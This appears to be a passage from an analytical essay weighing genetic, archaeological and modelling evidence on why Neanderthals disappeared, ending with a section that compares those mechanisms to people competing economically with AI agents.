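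The attackers' identity is less certain. *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe* (2016) concluded that they were most likely other Neanderthals, because archaeologists knew of no modern humans in the region at that time. The discoveries at Ranis have since weakened that argument. Cosnefroy and colleagues still favour Neanderthal attackers, mainly because the other known cases of cannibals using human bones to sharpen tools come from sites where only Neanderthals could have done it, but they don't rule out modern humans. They also suggest that modern humans moving into the wider region may have increased competition between Neanderthal groups, which could have contributed indirectly to the killings.

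The bones show that someone wounded some Neanderthals and ate others, but we can't tell from them whether violence or competition did more to end the population. Archaeologists know of no massacre by modern humans, but the two populations may still have fought. A spear in the belly may leave no mark on bone, and archaeologists have remains from only a few late Neanderthals. Peaceful competition would leave even less evidence, because a population that loses its best hunting grounds can shrink just by raising fewer children. Disease is also hard to detect, and Live Science reports no genetic evidence that modern humans' infections killed the Neanderthals.

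### Were there too few Neanderthals to last?

Small populations are prone to inbreeding as well as bad luck. Two genetic studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how vulnerable this made the late Neanderthals.

Fotiadou and colleagues analysed ten new Neanderthal mitochondrial genomes together with 49 published ones. Earlier European Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages, but 20 of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belonged to a single lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago, give or take 10,000 years. Archaeological sites follow a similar pattern, concentrated in southern France between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago and then spreading across Europe again. Cosimo Posth, one of the researchers, says in Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history* that the northern groups probably "perished" as the ice advanced, and that survivors from southwestern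 France then repopulated the continent. The researchers also found that the population fell rapidly from about 44,500 years ago to a minimum around 42,000 years ago.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues examined 27 Neanderthal remains from Belgium and France, which came from at least 11 individuals, according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026). When parents are closely related, their child's two copies of each chromosome are identical over long stretches. The team sequenced the genome of a Neanderthal woman from Goyet in detail and found no excess of such stretches. Among the individuals they could compare, none were first cousins or closer. None of the team's three measures of harmful mutations increased significantly from early to late Neanderthals. Benjamin Peter, also on the team, told BBC Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just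 got even stranger* that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

Both studies can be right, because a population can have low genetic diversity without inbreeding. Suppose a few families settle an empty island. Five hundred years later, they may have thousands of descendants, and nobody needs to marry a close relative. But the islanders still have only the genetic variants that the founders brought, plus a few new mutations. The woman from Goyet fits this description. The two copies of her genome differed at about 1.5 of every 10,000 positions, compared with 6 to 8 in early modern humans. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no genetic difference between her and a Neanderthal from Croatia, as one would expect if both came from a population that had spread fairly recently.

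Mitochondrial DNA also traces only the maternal line, and a lineage disappears when none of the women carrying it have daughters. The rest of the genome comes from many more ancestors. The Belgian males' Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, belong to lineages that separated about 118,000 years ago. So some older ancestry survived the changes of 65,000 years ago, even though most of the older maternal lineages did not.

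Nor would a collapse in numbers necessarily show up as poor genetic health. In a population with N breeding individuals, the share of genetic diversity left after t generations is roughly

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

If the breeding population fell to 500 and stayed there for 2,500 years, or about 86 generations, it would lose only 8 percent of its diversity. A population that small could disappear in a run of hard winters while its members' genomes still looked much like their ancestors'. The collapse is less certain than the earlier expansion. The evidence for it comes only from maternal DNA, and this type of analysis can show a decline that didn't happen if the samples come from only a few local groups.

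Other Neanderthals were less well connected. In *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)*, Ríos, Kivell and colleagues (2019) studied 13 related individuals who lived about 49,000 years ago. They found 17 congenital anomalies, including clefts in the top neck vertebra of four individuals, and attributed them to inbreeding. Massilani and colleagues estimate that earlier Neanderthals in the Altai Mountains of Siberia lived in populations of fewer than 50. Some modern human populations were also small. Sümer and colleagues estimate that the Ranis people belonged to a population of around 300, and two of its members had about as much of their genome in identical stretches as the Neanderthal from Croatia.

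Inbreeding may therefore have harmed some Neanderthal groups, but it can't explain the loss of all of them. The Belgian and French genomes are evidence against genetic decline as the main cause in that region. They are compatible with a population that was too small to survive bad luck, or one that a stronger competitor displaced.

### How much of the population did modern humans absorb?

Neanderthals have billions of living descendants. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals on average, and individual shares range from 1 to 4 percent, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). The share has been fairly stable for a long time. Among the 715 ancient Europeans in the paper's data, it averaged 2.4 percent in hunter-gatherers and 2.1 percent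 in the early farmers who came later.

Geneticists can date the mixing from the length of the Neanderthal segments. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and each later generation breaks them into shorter pieces. After t generations, the pieces average about 100/t centimorgans, a unit of genetic distance along a chromosome. The Ranis people lived soon after the mixing, so their Neanderthal segments were still long and gave a relatively precise date. Sümer and colleagues date the main episode of mixing to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago and find that all non-Africans sequenced so far carry DNA from it.

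Living people's DNA, with its 2 percent Neanderthal share, can't show whether modern human groups absorbed most Neanderthals or very few. If 1,000 Neanderthals merged with 49,000 modern humans, the combined population would have 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry. Those 1,000 would be a fifth of all Neanderthals if there were only 5,000. Tsoupas and colleagues cite estimates that the share was originally 6 to 10 percent, before natural selection removed many of the harmful variants.

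Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for recent modern human DNA in ten of the Neanderthals from Belgium and France and found none. These Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the two populations could first have met. Segments inherited from mixing 500 generations earlier would average only 0.2 centimorgans, but a few should still be longer than 1. The longest candidate measured 0.41, and it probably came from much older mixing or from ancestors common to both populations. In the paper, 500 generations is only an upper limit on the time since first contact anywhere, though Nature Asia describes it as a possible period of overlap. In Belgium, the two populations may not have overlapped at all.

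Geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 sequenced modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had some Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. Neanderthal groups had included mixed descendants much earlier, since Neanderthals got about 5 percent of their ancestry from modern humans roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, according to *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins*.

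One explanation is that the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans. Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum suggested to BBC Science Focus that late Neanderthals were losing fertile people to modern human groups, which could have contributed to their disappearance. If 1 percent of each generation left and births did not make up for it, the population would shrink by almost two-thirds in 100 generations. But births would normally make up for such a small loss, because fewer people would be sharing the same food. Stringer's explanation therefore works best for a population already struggling to replace itself.

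Bossoms Mesa and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as poorer survival or fertility among mixed children. It may also be that only a few Neanderthal groups mixed with modern humans, and all later modern humans descended from that mixed population. Most Neanderthal bones would then show no sign of mixing. Most of the mixing probably took place outside northwestern Europe, because the Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to that of the Croatian individual than to that of the woman from Goyet. So some Neanderthals were certainly absorbed, but we have no direct evidence that those in Belgium and France were. Even where Neanderthals were absorbed, their communities disappeared and only some of their DNA survives.

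### Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*

Modern humans are the only surviving hominins, the branch of primates that split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. The last Denisovans and the last *Homo floresiensis* also disappeared within roughly the past 50,000 years, as modern humans spread through Asia. This timing is not enough to conclude that our species eliminated all of its relatives in the same way.

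The Denisovans were a sister group of the Neanderthals in Asia. Researchers know them from a small number of fossils and from their DNA, which makes up a few percent of the genomes of people in New Guinea and Australia. Massilani and colleagues list two individuals from Denisova Cave in Siberia who lived about 205,000 and 65,000 years ago. A rib from the Tibetan Plateau is between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. Modern humans clearly had children with Denisovans. But nobody knows when or where the last Denisovans lived, and there are too few skeletons to look for patterns of injury, hunger or inbreeding.

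*Homo floresiensis* was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its discoverers first thought it had survived until less than 20,000 years ago, which would have meant a very long overlap with modern humans. In 2016 they redated the youngest bones to about 60,000 years ago and the youngest stone tools to about 50,000. The first signs of modern humans in the same cave date from around 46,000 years ago. These dates are compatible with modern humans having replaced *Homo floresiensis*, but they don't show that the two ever met. The island had also become much drier by about 61,000 years ago, and the small elephants that *Homo floresiensis* ate became scarce. Geneticists have found no trace of interbreeding in people who live near the cave today.

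Some hominins disappeared without any contact with modern humans. The last known *Homo erectus* on Java lived more than 100,000 years ago, before modern humans are likely to have arrived. In the Altai, Neanderthals replaced other Neanderthals between about 110,000 and 70,000 years ago. Early modern humans were vulnerable too, as Sümer and colleagues found no detectable descendants of the Ranis population or of the groups represented by two other early individuals, from Siberia and Romania. Small populations of hunters evidently disappeared fairly often, whoever their neighbours were, so the loss of every other hominin does not point to any one cause.

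The arrival of modern humans helps explain why the Neanderthals' last decline was permanent. After the cold period around 65,000 years ago, survivors in southwestern France could spread back into land that was empty or thinly populated. After 40,000 years ago, modern humans occupied much of that land, and any surviving Neanderthals did not recover, so in effect they failed the invasion test. Competition for food could have caused this, but so could violence or young Neanderthals leaving to live with the newcomers.

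## Which explanations of Neanderthal replacement do the models support?

Bones and DNA are consistent with several causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance, so researchers have also built models of ice-age Europe in which they can add or remove a possible cause and see whether the Neanderthals still disappear. They usually do. In some models, modern humans outcompete the Neanderthals by getting more food from the same land, but in others the Neanderthals disappear even though modern humans have no advantage or are absent.

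### Competition for food

Genetic Literacy Project's *Computer model answers questions surrounding Neanderthal extinction* (2016) points out a difficulty for any explanation based on competition, which is that modern humans entered Neanderthal territory in smaller numbers than the Neanderthals already there. In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki showed how a small group could still win. They added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. A group's culture level z, roughly its stock of useful skills and tools, changes at the rate

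dz/dt = δN − γz

where N is the size of the group, δ is how much each person adds to the stock and γ is how quickly the group forgets. Larger groups sustain more culture, and more culture lets the same land feed more people. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* explains that this feedback can produce two stable states, a small population with little culture and a large population with a lot.

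Suppose a region can feed 300 people with simple tools or 1,000 with advanced ones, and that it takes 500 people to keep the advanced tools in use. A group of 300 and a group of 1,000 would each stay that size, even if their members were equally intelligent. Suppose a few dozen people with advanced tools then move in among 300 Neanderthals. If their population grows faster than they forget how to make and use the tools, it passes 500 and they keep them. Suppose also that each newcomer reduces the Neanderthals' food supply half as much as another Neanderthal would. A thousand newcomers then reduce it as much as 500 extra Neanderthals would, on land that can feed only 300, so the Neanderthals die out. This fits Gilpin and colleagues' finding that Neanderthals were more likely to die out when populations grow faster than culture changes.

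The weak point is the assumption that modern humans arrived with more culture. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, note that archaeologists can't tell apart the tools the two groups used in the Middle East just before the replacement. More elaborate tools and art spread during or after the replacement, so they may have resulted from the expansion.

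Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, modeled the densities of competing Neanderthal and modern human populations as people moved through a landscape with changing temperature, rainfall and vegetation. In the model, both groups eat the same food and a small fraction of them interbreed, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. Between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago, the climate repeatedly warmed or cooled within decades or centuries. These swings mattered in some regions of the model, particularly northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction overall. The model produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

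This result depends partly on the type of model. Equations for average densities leave out chance, so nothing in them would make one of two equally able populations replace the other. Timmermann also had to choose the size of the advantage, so the simulation shows that a large advantage could have caused the extinction, but it isn't independent evidence that modern humans had one.

A newer model by Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo, published in *Science Advances* in November 2026, gives modern humans no technological advantage. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* describes how they used climate simulations and the remains of prey animals to estimate how much food was available in Europe in each millennium between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. They then simulated Neanderthal bands on that landscape, either alone or with modern human populations of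 various sizes. *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (Sawczuk, 2026) reports that Neanderthals survived in 98 percent of the runs in which modern human numbers stayed low, even when the environment changed severely. Extinction became much more likely when modern humans multiplied and spread. Competition for food contributed without any need for fighting, but the loss of contact between Neanderthal groups mattered more.

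*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) uses a classification tree to split its runs into groups by the conditions that best predict the result. In one branch of 12,982 runs, 98.2 percent ended in extinction. Sawczuk's 98 percent is for survival, and both figures can be right if they describe different runs. At least 82 percent of all 15,520 runs must have ended in extinction, so modern humans can have stayed few in only a minority of them.

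Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose to run, so neither is the probability that modern humans caused the real extinction. The scenarios differed partly in the size of the modern human population, so the model is better at showing how a growing population would affect the Neanderthals than at explaining why it grew. Better tools or a wider diet could still explain that growth.

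### Replacement by luck and migration

In Chesson's terms, the two species in Kolodny and Feldman's model overlap completely and neither has an advantage. Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another takes its territory, regardless of species. Occasionally a band from Africa, where all bands are modern, takes the territory instead. Under these rules, the Neanderthals always disappear eventually.

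To see why, suppose Europe has room for only four bands. Three are Neanderthal, and the fourth is a modern band that has just settled. If nobody else arrives, the descendants of a single band will eventually fill all four territories. Each band is equally likely to be that one, so the modern band has a 1 in 4 chance of taking over and a 3 in 4 chance of dying out. These odds favour the Neanderthals, but if the modern band dies out, another can come from Africa and try again. The chance that the Neanderthals survive k separate attempts is

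(3/4)ᵏ

which is 24 percent after five attempts, 6 percent after ten and 0.3 percent after twenty. If modern humans ever fill all four territories, no Neanderthals are left elsewhere to return. Modern humans can lose many times, but the Neanderthals can lose only once.

With 100 bands, each newcomer has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over, so replacement takes about 100 attempts on average. A small advantage for the Neanderthals would not change this much. If their bands were 1 percent more likely than modern ones to fill an empty territory, each newcomer's chance would be about 1 in 170 by the standard formula for such processes. But with a 10 percent advantage, the chance would be about 1 in 138,000. Replacement would still be certain eventually, but it would probably take longer than the few thousand years it actually took.

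Kolodny and Feldman also let bands migrate in both directions. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers crossed each way, Neanderthals took over both continents in only about a tenth of the runs. Neanderthals had an even chance only when a band in Europe was 100 times as likely to migrate as a band in Africa. A large population is harder for newcomers to take over, and it also sends out more migrants.

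Whether luck could have replaced the Neanderthals quickly enough depends on how often territories changed hands. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman would reject luck as an explanation only if a territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. They assume that the two species overlapped for 12,000 years, so their threshold is about 24 changes per territory. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, the same number of changes would mean one about every 200 years, which is still believable.

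Luck is a less plausible explanation if there were many Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman cite estimates of 5,000 to 70,000. With 70,000 people in bands of 50, there would be 14 times as many bands as with 5,000, and the number of changes needed rises roughly in proportion. Each territory would have to change hands about every 36 years, even with a 12,000-year overlap. To keep luck plausible with 70,000 people, Kolodny and Feldman assume groups of 1,000, but hunter-gatherers are unlikely to have lived and died out in such large units. They present luck as a null hypothesis, the simple explanation that others have to improve on, and don't say that it is what happened.

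### Small numbers and low fertility

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They used VORTEX, a program conservation biologists use to assess endangered species, to simulate individual births, deaths and matings over 10,000 years. Starting populations ranged from 50 to 5,000 people, and each setting was run ten times. The researchers took birth and death rates from data on modern humans, so they did not assume that Neanderthals were inferior.

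Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to cause extinction in the models. At the levels of harmful mutation that geneticists estimate for modern humans, only populations that started with 50 people were at risk. The genomes from Belgium and France further weaken this explanation.

Difficulty finding mates was much more dangerous. Biologists call the disadvantages of living at low density Allee effects. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

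E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

Here p₀ is the share of women who would give birth each year if mates were easy to find, N is the population and A is the population size at which this share falls by half. Vaesen and colleagues set p₀ at about a third, which means a birth every three years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, the average interval rises to about four years, and all ten runs ended in extinction. The decline accelerates because the interval lengthens as the population shrinks, reaching almost five years at 500 people. With A at 200, the starting interval is 3.6 years, and at least one run in ten ended in extinction.

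These intervals are unremarkable, since averages among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Vaesen and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is realistic. But groups with four-year intervals can persist if enough of their children survive, whereas the model lowers births without changing death rates. The effect would also have to be implausibly strong to drive a population of 70,000 extinct. That requires an interval of 3.84 years, which makes A roughly 19,000, so difficulty finding partners would have to halve births in a population of 19,000. This could happen only if the population consisted of many small groups with little contact.

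An even smaller change could be enough if it lasted. In 2019, Anna Degioanni and colleagues calculated that a drop of less than 4 percent in the fertility of young Neanderthal women could have led to extinction within 10,000 years. A population of 70,000 that shrinks by 2.8 percent every 25-year generation falls to about one person in that time. But the decline has to continue for 400 generations, so something has to keep the population from recovering as fewer people share the food.

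The larger difficulty for both models is explaining why the Neanderthals disappeared when they did. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that put the effective Neanderthal population (roughly, the number of breeding adults) at no more than 3,000 to 3,900 for most of the last 400,000 years. This small population survived many cold periods, then disappeared soon after modern humans arrived. Climate alone does not explain this. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* models Spain and Portugal and reports that two severe cold periods greatly reduced Neanderthal numbers but caused extinction only if the population was already fragile. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and separated them from one another. If so, small numbers would explain why the Neanderthals were vulnerable, and the arrival of modern humans would explain when they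 died out.

### Absorption through repeated mixing

In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025), no Neanderthal group dies out. Each group keeps a constant number of breeding adults, and a few modern humans occasionally join it from a population so large that it never runs short of migrants. People choose partners at random, and neither species has a genetic advantage. The migrants dilute each group's Neanderthal ancestry.

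Suppose an arrival makes a group 10 percent modern. Once the newcomers have mixed in, 81 percent of people carry two Neanderthal copies of a typical gene, 18 percent carry one copy from each species and 1 percent carry two modern copies. The next arrival dilutes the Neanderthal share again. If newcomers make up a fraction x of the breeding adults in each generation, the Neanderthal share after t generations is

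(1 − x)ᵗ

At 1 percent per generation, Neanderthal ancestry falls to 1 percent of the total after 458 generations, or about 11,500 years. At half a percent, it takes about 23,000 years. Both figures fall within the 10,000 to 30,000 years that Amadei and colleagues calculate for almost complete genetic substitution.

The model's main problem is that mixed groups should have existed long before the process ended. At 1 percent per generation, almost two-thirds of a group's ancestry would be modern human after 100 generations. Yet none of the 16 late Neanderthals with nuclear DNA had a recent modern human ancestor. Mixing could have been concentrated in regions that geneticists haven't sampled, but the model is meant to explain the disappearance of the whole population. Its shortest estimate of how long the process took is also about twice the minimum overlap of 5,000 years in Europe, though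 contact in the Middle East could have begun earlier.

Modern human DNA is better evidence of repeated mixing, but in the opposite direction, from Neanderthals into modern humans. Tsoupas and colleagues found that the Neanderthal share of early European hunter-gatherers' DNA increases from the southeast of the continent to the northwest. We would expect this if modern humans kept having children with Neanderthals as they spread across Europe, and raised those children in their own groups. Such mixing explains why Neanderthal DNA survives, but it does not by itself explain why Neanderthal communities disappeared.

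### Loss of contact between groups

Contact between groups mattered in the models of Vidal-Cordasco's team and of Vaesen and colleagues. The archaeologist Ariane Burke studied it directly in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (2026), written with Pomeroy and colleagues. They used archaeological sites, geography and climate variability to model which parts of Europe suited each species. ScienceAlert reports that the best areas for Neanderthals were less well connected than those for modern humans. Burke calls networks of connected groups "a safety net", because people can learn from neighbours where the animals have gone, find partners among them and move onto their land during a crisis.

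A standard model of scattered populations, which the American ecologist Richard Levins introduced in 1969, shows how much this can matter. Each Neanderthal band dies out at a rate e, and bands settle empty territories at a rate c. If modern humans permanently occupy a share D of all territories, the share that Neanderthals hold settles at

1 − D − e/c

or at zero if the result is negative. Suppose e/c is 0.4. Without modern humans, Neanderthals hold 60 percent of the territories. If modern humans occupy 30 percent, Neanderthals hold 30 percent. If modern humans occupy 60 percent, Neanderthals die out, although 40 percent of the land is still free and nobody has driven them from a territory they held. The surviving bands are simply too far apart to resettle places where others have died out. Poor connections have the same effect, because they reduce c.

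Burke's team found that the two networks differed, but a map of suitable habitat can't show that the difference was enough to cause extinction, and it isn't direct evidence of which groups visited each other. The DNA from Belgium and Croatia suggests that at least some late Neanderthals had spread widely and fairly recently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all groups were isolated for a long time.

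On the same maps, the habitats of the two species never overlapped by more than 5 percent, according to Manners, in *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*. But Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined climate simulations with archaeological sites and concluded that both species exploited similar niches. Both results could be correct. A small overlap might mean that the species rarely competed, but it could also mean that modern humans had already displaced the Neanderthals from places that suited both. To tell which, archaeologists would need to know where Neanderthals lived just before modern humans reached each region.

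### What evidence would separate the explanations?

All these models are built to reproduce the same outcome, in which a population of thousands or tens of thousands falls to zero within several thousand years. This outcome is easy to reproduce, because a loss of a few percent per generation is enough and many mechanisms can cause it. A model that reproduces the disappearance shows that its mechanism could have been sufficient under certain conditions, but not that it was the cause, since other models reproduce the disappearance equally well.

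The models do agree on some points. In the three that tested climate change alone, it was usually not enough to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. Modern humans also have some role in every explanation except those based purely on small Neanderthal numbers, which have difficulty accounting for the timing. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, a 2021 survey of 216 researchers, found that most regarded demography as the main cause but were deeply divided over competition and the environment. Demography is only part of an answer, because it doesn't explain why births stopped keeping up with deaths.

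To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need evidence on which the models disagree.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans got more food from the same land | Modern humans increase steadily once established, and Neanderthals go hungry | Different diets, or long periods in which modern humans lose ground |
| Luck and repeated migration | Modern human numbers sometimes rise and then fall again before the final takeover | Rapid replacement in every region, even where Neanderthals were numerous |
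| Small numbers alone | Neanderthals disappear from many regions before modern humans arrive | Extinction closely follows modern human arrival everywhere |
| Absorption | Late Neanderthals have more and more modern human ancestry | Unmixed Neanderthals in every region until the end |
| Loss of contact | Late groups become more isolated as modern humans settle between them | Late groups remain closely connected until they disappear |

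Some evidence that looks useful fits several explanations. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, found that the two species overlapped for longer where plant growth was high and stable and there were more small and medium-sized prey. Competition for food could explain this, because plentiful prey would reduce the pressure. But more prey would also support more Neanderthal bands, and larger populations take longer to disappear by chance or from low fertility. In regions with poor or unstable plant growth, Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon afterwards. The regions where they disappeared before modern humans arrived are more informative, because competition with modern humans can't have caused those losses.

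Evidence that modern humans became common in a region and then declined sharply would be more useful. Kolodny and Feldman argue that such a decline would make a strong modern human advantage unlikely. The people of Ranis left no detectable descendants, but they numbered only a few hundred, so their disappearance doesn't show that modern humans were ever common there. It would take many more well-dated sites to find out whether such a rise and decline happened.

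Genomes from the last 2,000 years of Neanderthal life in several regions would test two explanations. Long stretches of modern human DNA would support absorption, while growing differences between regions and more inbreeding would support a loss of contact between groups. Teeth could help test the others, because their chemistry records diet and the age at which a child stopped breastfeeding, which is a rough guide to the time between births. If birth intervals lengthened before modern humans arrived, the Neanderthals were already struggling. If they lengthened only afterwards, and both species were eating the same animals, the case for competition would be much stronger.

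## What carries over from Neanderthals to humans among AI agents?

People often cite Neanderthals as a warning about AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AI systems to an invasive species that could outcompete people, and it lists Neanderthals with woolly mammoths among the species that humans helped drive to extinction. The Neanderthal comparison is most relevant to a peaceful economy if Neanderthals lost a competition for food, and almost irrelevant if they were simply too few to survive bad luck. Since the evidence doesn't settle which cause was responsible, it makes sense to consider each one separately and look for its counterpart in an economy.

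| Possible cause | Nearest counterpart among AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Killing or seizure by agents | No, because the question supposes there is none |
| Competition for food | Competition for energy, land and customers | Yes, although agents need no food |
| Small numbers | Too few people to survive a run of bad years | Not for humanity, but perhaps for some communities and skills |
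| Repeated arrivals from a larger population | New copies of agents, started wherever there is spare compute | Yes, and more strongly |
| Loss of contact between groups | Human-run businesses with few human suppliers, customers or trainees nearby | Partly, because distance matters less today |
| Absorption | Humans and machines becoming parts of a single unit | Only loosely |

### Energy, land and customers

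If Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same herds, a reindeer that one group ate was lost to the other. An AI agent eats nothing, but it can still compete for farmland. To take invented figures, imagine a hectare that yields $1,500 worth of wheat a year, or enough solar power to run 100 AI chips. If each chip earned ten cents an hour after all other costs, the hectare would bring in

100 × $0.10 × 8,760 hours = $87,600

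a year. Wheat would have to cost 58 times as much before a farmer could match that. In practice, companies would probably cover deserts and rooftops first, and each chip would earn less as more came into use, so food prices would rise by much less. But farmland could still go to buyers with no interest in food.

Neanderthals lived on what they caught, whereas people today depend on customers for their living. A bookkeeper can lose her income to an AI agent that uses hardly any land or energy, even while the fields around her town produce as much as ever. But people who depend on buyers and sellers may also gain from more capable agents by trading with them.

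### Small numbers and new arrivals

Neanderthals never numbered more than tens of thousands and lived in groups of five to 15, according to Down To Earth's *Neanderthals died out 40,000 years ago*. Today's population of eight billion people is more than 100,000 times as large. A decline of 2.8 percent per generation could have driven the Neanderthals extinct in 10,000 years. At that rate, today's population would take slightly more than 10,000 years just to fall to 70,000, a high estimate of Neanderthal numbers.

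However, a population stays large only while its members can make a living, so large numbers are not a separate defence. *Not by demography alone* argues that demographic causes of extinction act both through and alongside competition and the environment. Our numbers protect us from accidents, such as a hard winter or a shortage of partners, and give us time, but they would not stop a steady loss of livelihoods.

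Small numbers could matter sooner for particular skills. In the model by Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, a group's stock of skills settles at δN/γ, in proportion to N, the number of people who maintain it. If nine in ten human accountants left the profession and the same rule applied, the rest would sustain only a tenth of the know-how. They would find it harder to win clients back if agents became expensive or unreliable. Written records slow the forgetting, so the real loss would be smaller.

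The idea that newcomers keep replacing those that fail applies better to AI agents than to ice-age humans. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans could fail many times because more bands kept coming from Africa. The seven AI models that tried to run businesses for Bottleneck Labs cost about $450 each, including their purchases, and all failed. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost $45,000, so an investor who expected one in a hundred to succeed could pay for them all and copy any that worked. A person takes about two decades to raise and train, and someone whose business fails may not have the savings to try again.

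Neanderthals had no influence over how many modern humans were born in Africa, but people can limit the number of AI agents, at least for as long as they keep a say in such decisions. AI agents run on chips from factories that people own, in data centres that governments can inspect, tax or close.

### Absorption without children

Down To Earth points out that there is more Neanderthal DNA today than ever before because so many living humans carry it. Humans and software can't have children together, so AI agents can't absorb humans in this way.

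The closest parallel is a proposal by the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg. Bownds (2025) reproduces the opening of their paper in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* They suggest that people and AI could come to depend on each other so heavily that natural selection acts on the combination as a whole. They call such a unit, made of once-independent parts, an evolutionary individual. The complex cells of animals and plants began this way, when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes.

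*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) says that dependence alone would not be enough, and that offspring must also inherit the pairing of human and AI. For example, each child might receive an AI system copied from those of its parents. Pairs would then differ, leave more or fewer descendants, and pass on whatever made them successful. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) adds a commercial version, in which a company could encode its routines, training and decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. Market competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and these companies would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system.

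Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees humans the position of the nucleus. They could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Humans in that position might be numerous and well fed, but they would decide nothing. Hochberg, in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organization. Stability is a reasonable standard for cells, which have no wishes. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats whether a human–AI combination would also be a single mind as a separate question. If it were not, the people inside it would still have wishes of their own, and a stable organization could make them miserable.

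No human–AI pairing meets Rainey's condition today. People can change assistants in minutes, and children soon replace the phones and subscriptions that some parents hand down. The commercial version would require less change, because companies already copy software. But restaurant chains have long copied their branches and trained staff to follow the manual, and the cooks have not become parts of a new organism. They can quit and work elsewhere. Rainey's scenario would become more realistic if people could no longer earn a living outside such companies.

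### What humans have that Neanderthals lacked

People decide which AI agents to build, and they own the ones now in use, whereas Neanderthals neither designed modern humans nor received income from them. This is probably the largest difference, but it protects owners more than others. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes a hypothetical company with a human owner and machine-based operations, and predicts that such arrangements will enrich those who control AI while others become unemployed and poor.

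AI agents also learn from human culture. They can read human languages and interpret contracts, which makes agreements with them easier than agreements between Neanderthals and modern humans, who may have shared no language. But the same training teaches them to do work people are paid for, which increases the niche overlap. For example, an agent trained on millions of financial accounts kept by people competes with bookkeepers.

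Scientific American offers the hope that machines, which need neither oxygen nor food, might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us. It also points out that new ways of living don't always eliminate old ones, since bacteria still exist long after the first animals evolved. But machines that don't need clean air or fertile soil have no reason of their own to preserve them. Two species of grazer both depend on the meadow they share, whereas a data centre could still operate there if the meadow turned to dust. Agents also wouldn't leave for the outer planets while a field near a power station was cheaper.

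Finally, the law today protects people's claims to their land, as long as courts enforce it. We have no evidence that Neanderthals could appeal to any authority that modern humans also recognized.

### A faster rival with no fixed ceiling

If modern humans replaced the Neanderthals through competition, they may have needed only a small advantage. *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* assumes that the two populations competed without war and calculates how similar they must have been for the replacement to take 5,000 to 10,000 years. It finds a similarity of 0.992 to 0.997, where 1 means identical. Because the model assumes competition, this result is not evidence that competition caused the extinction.

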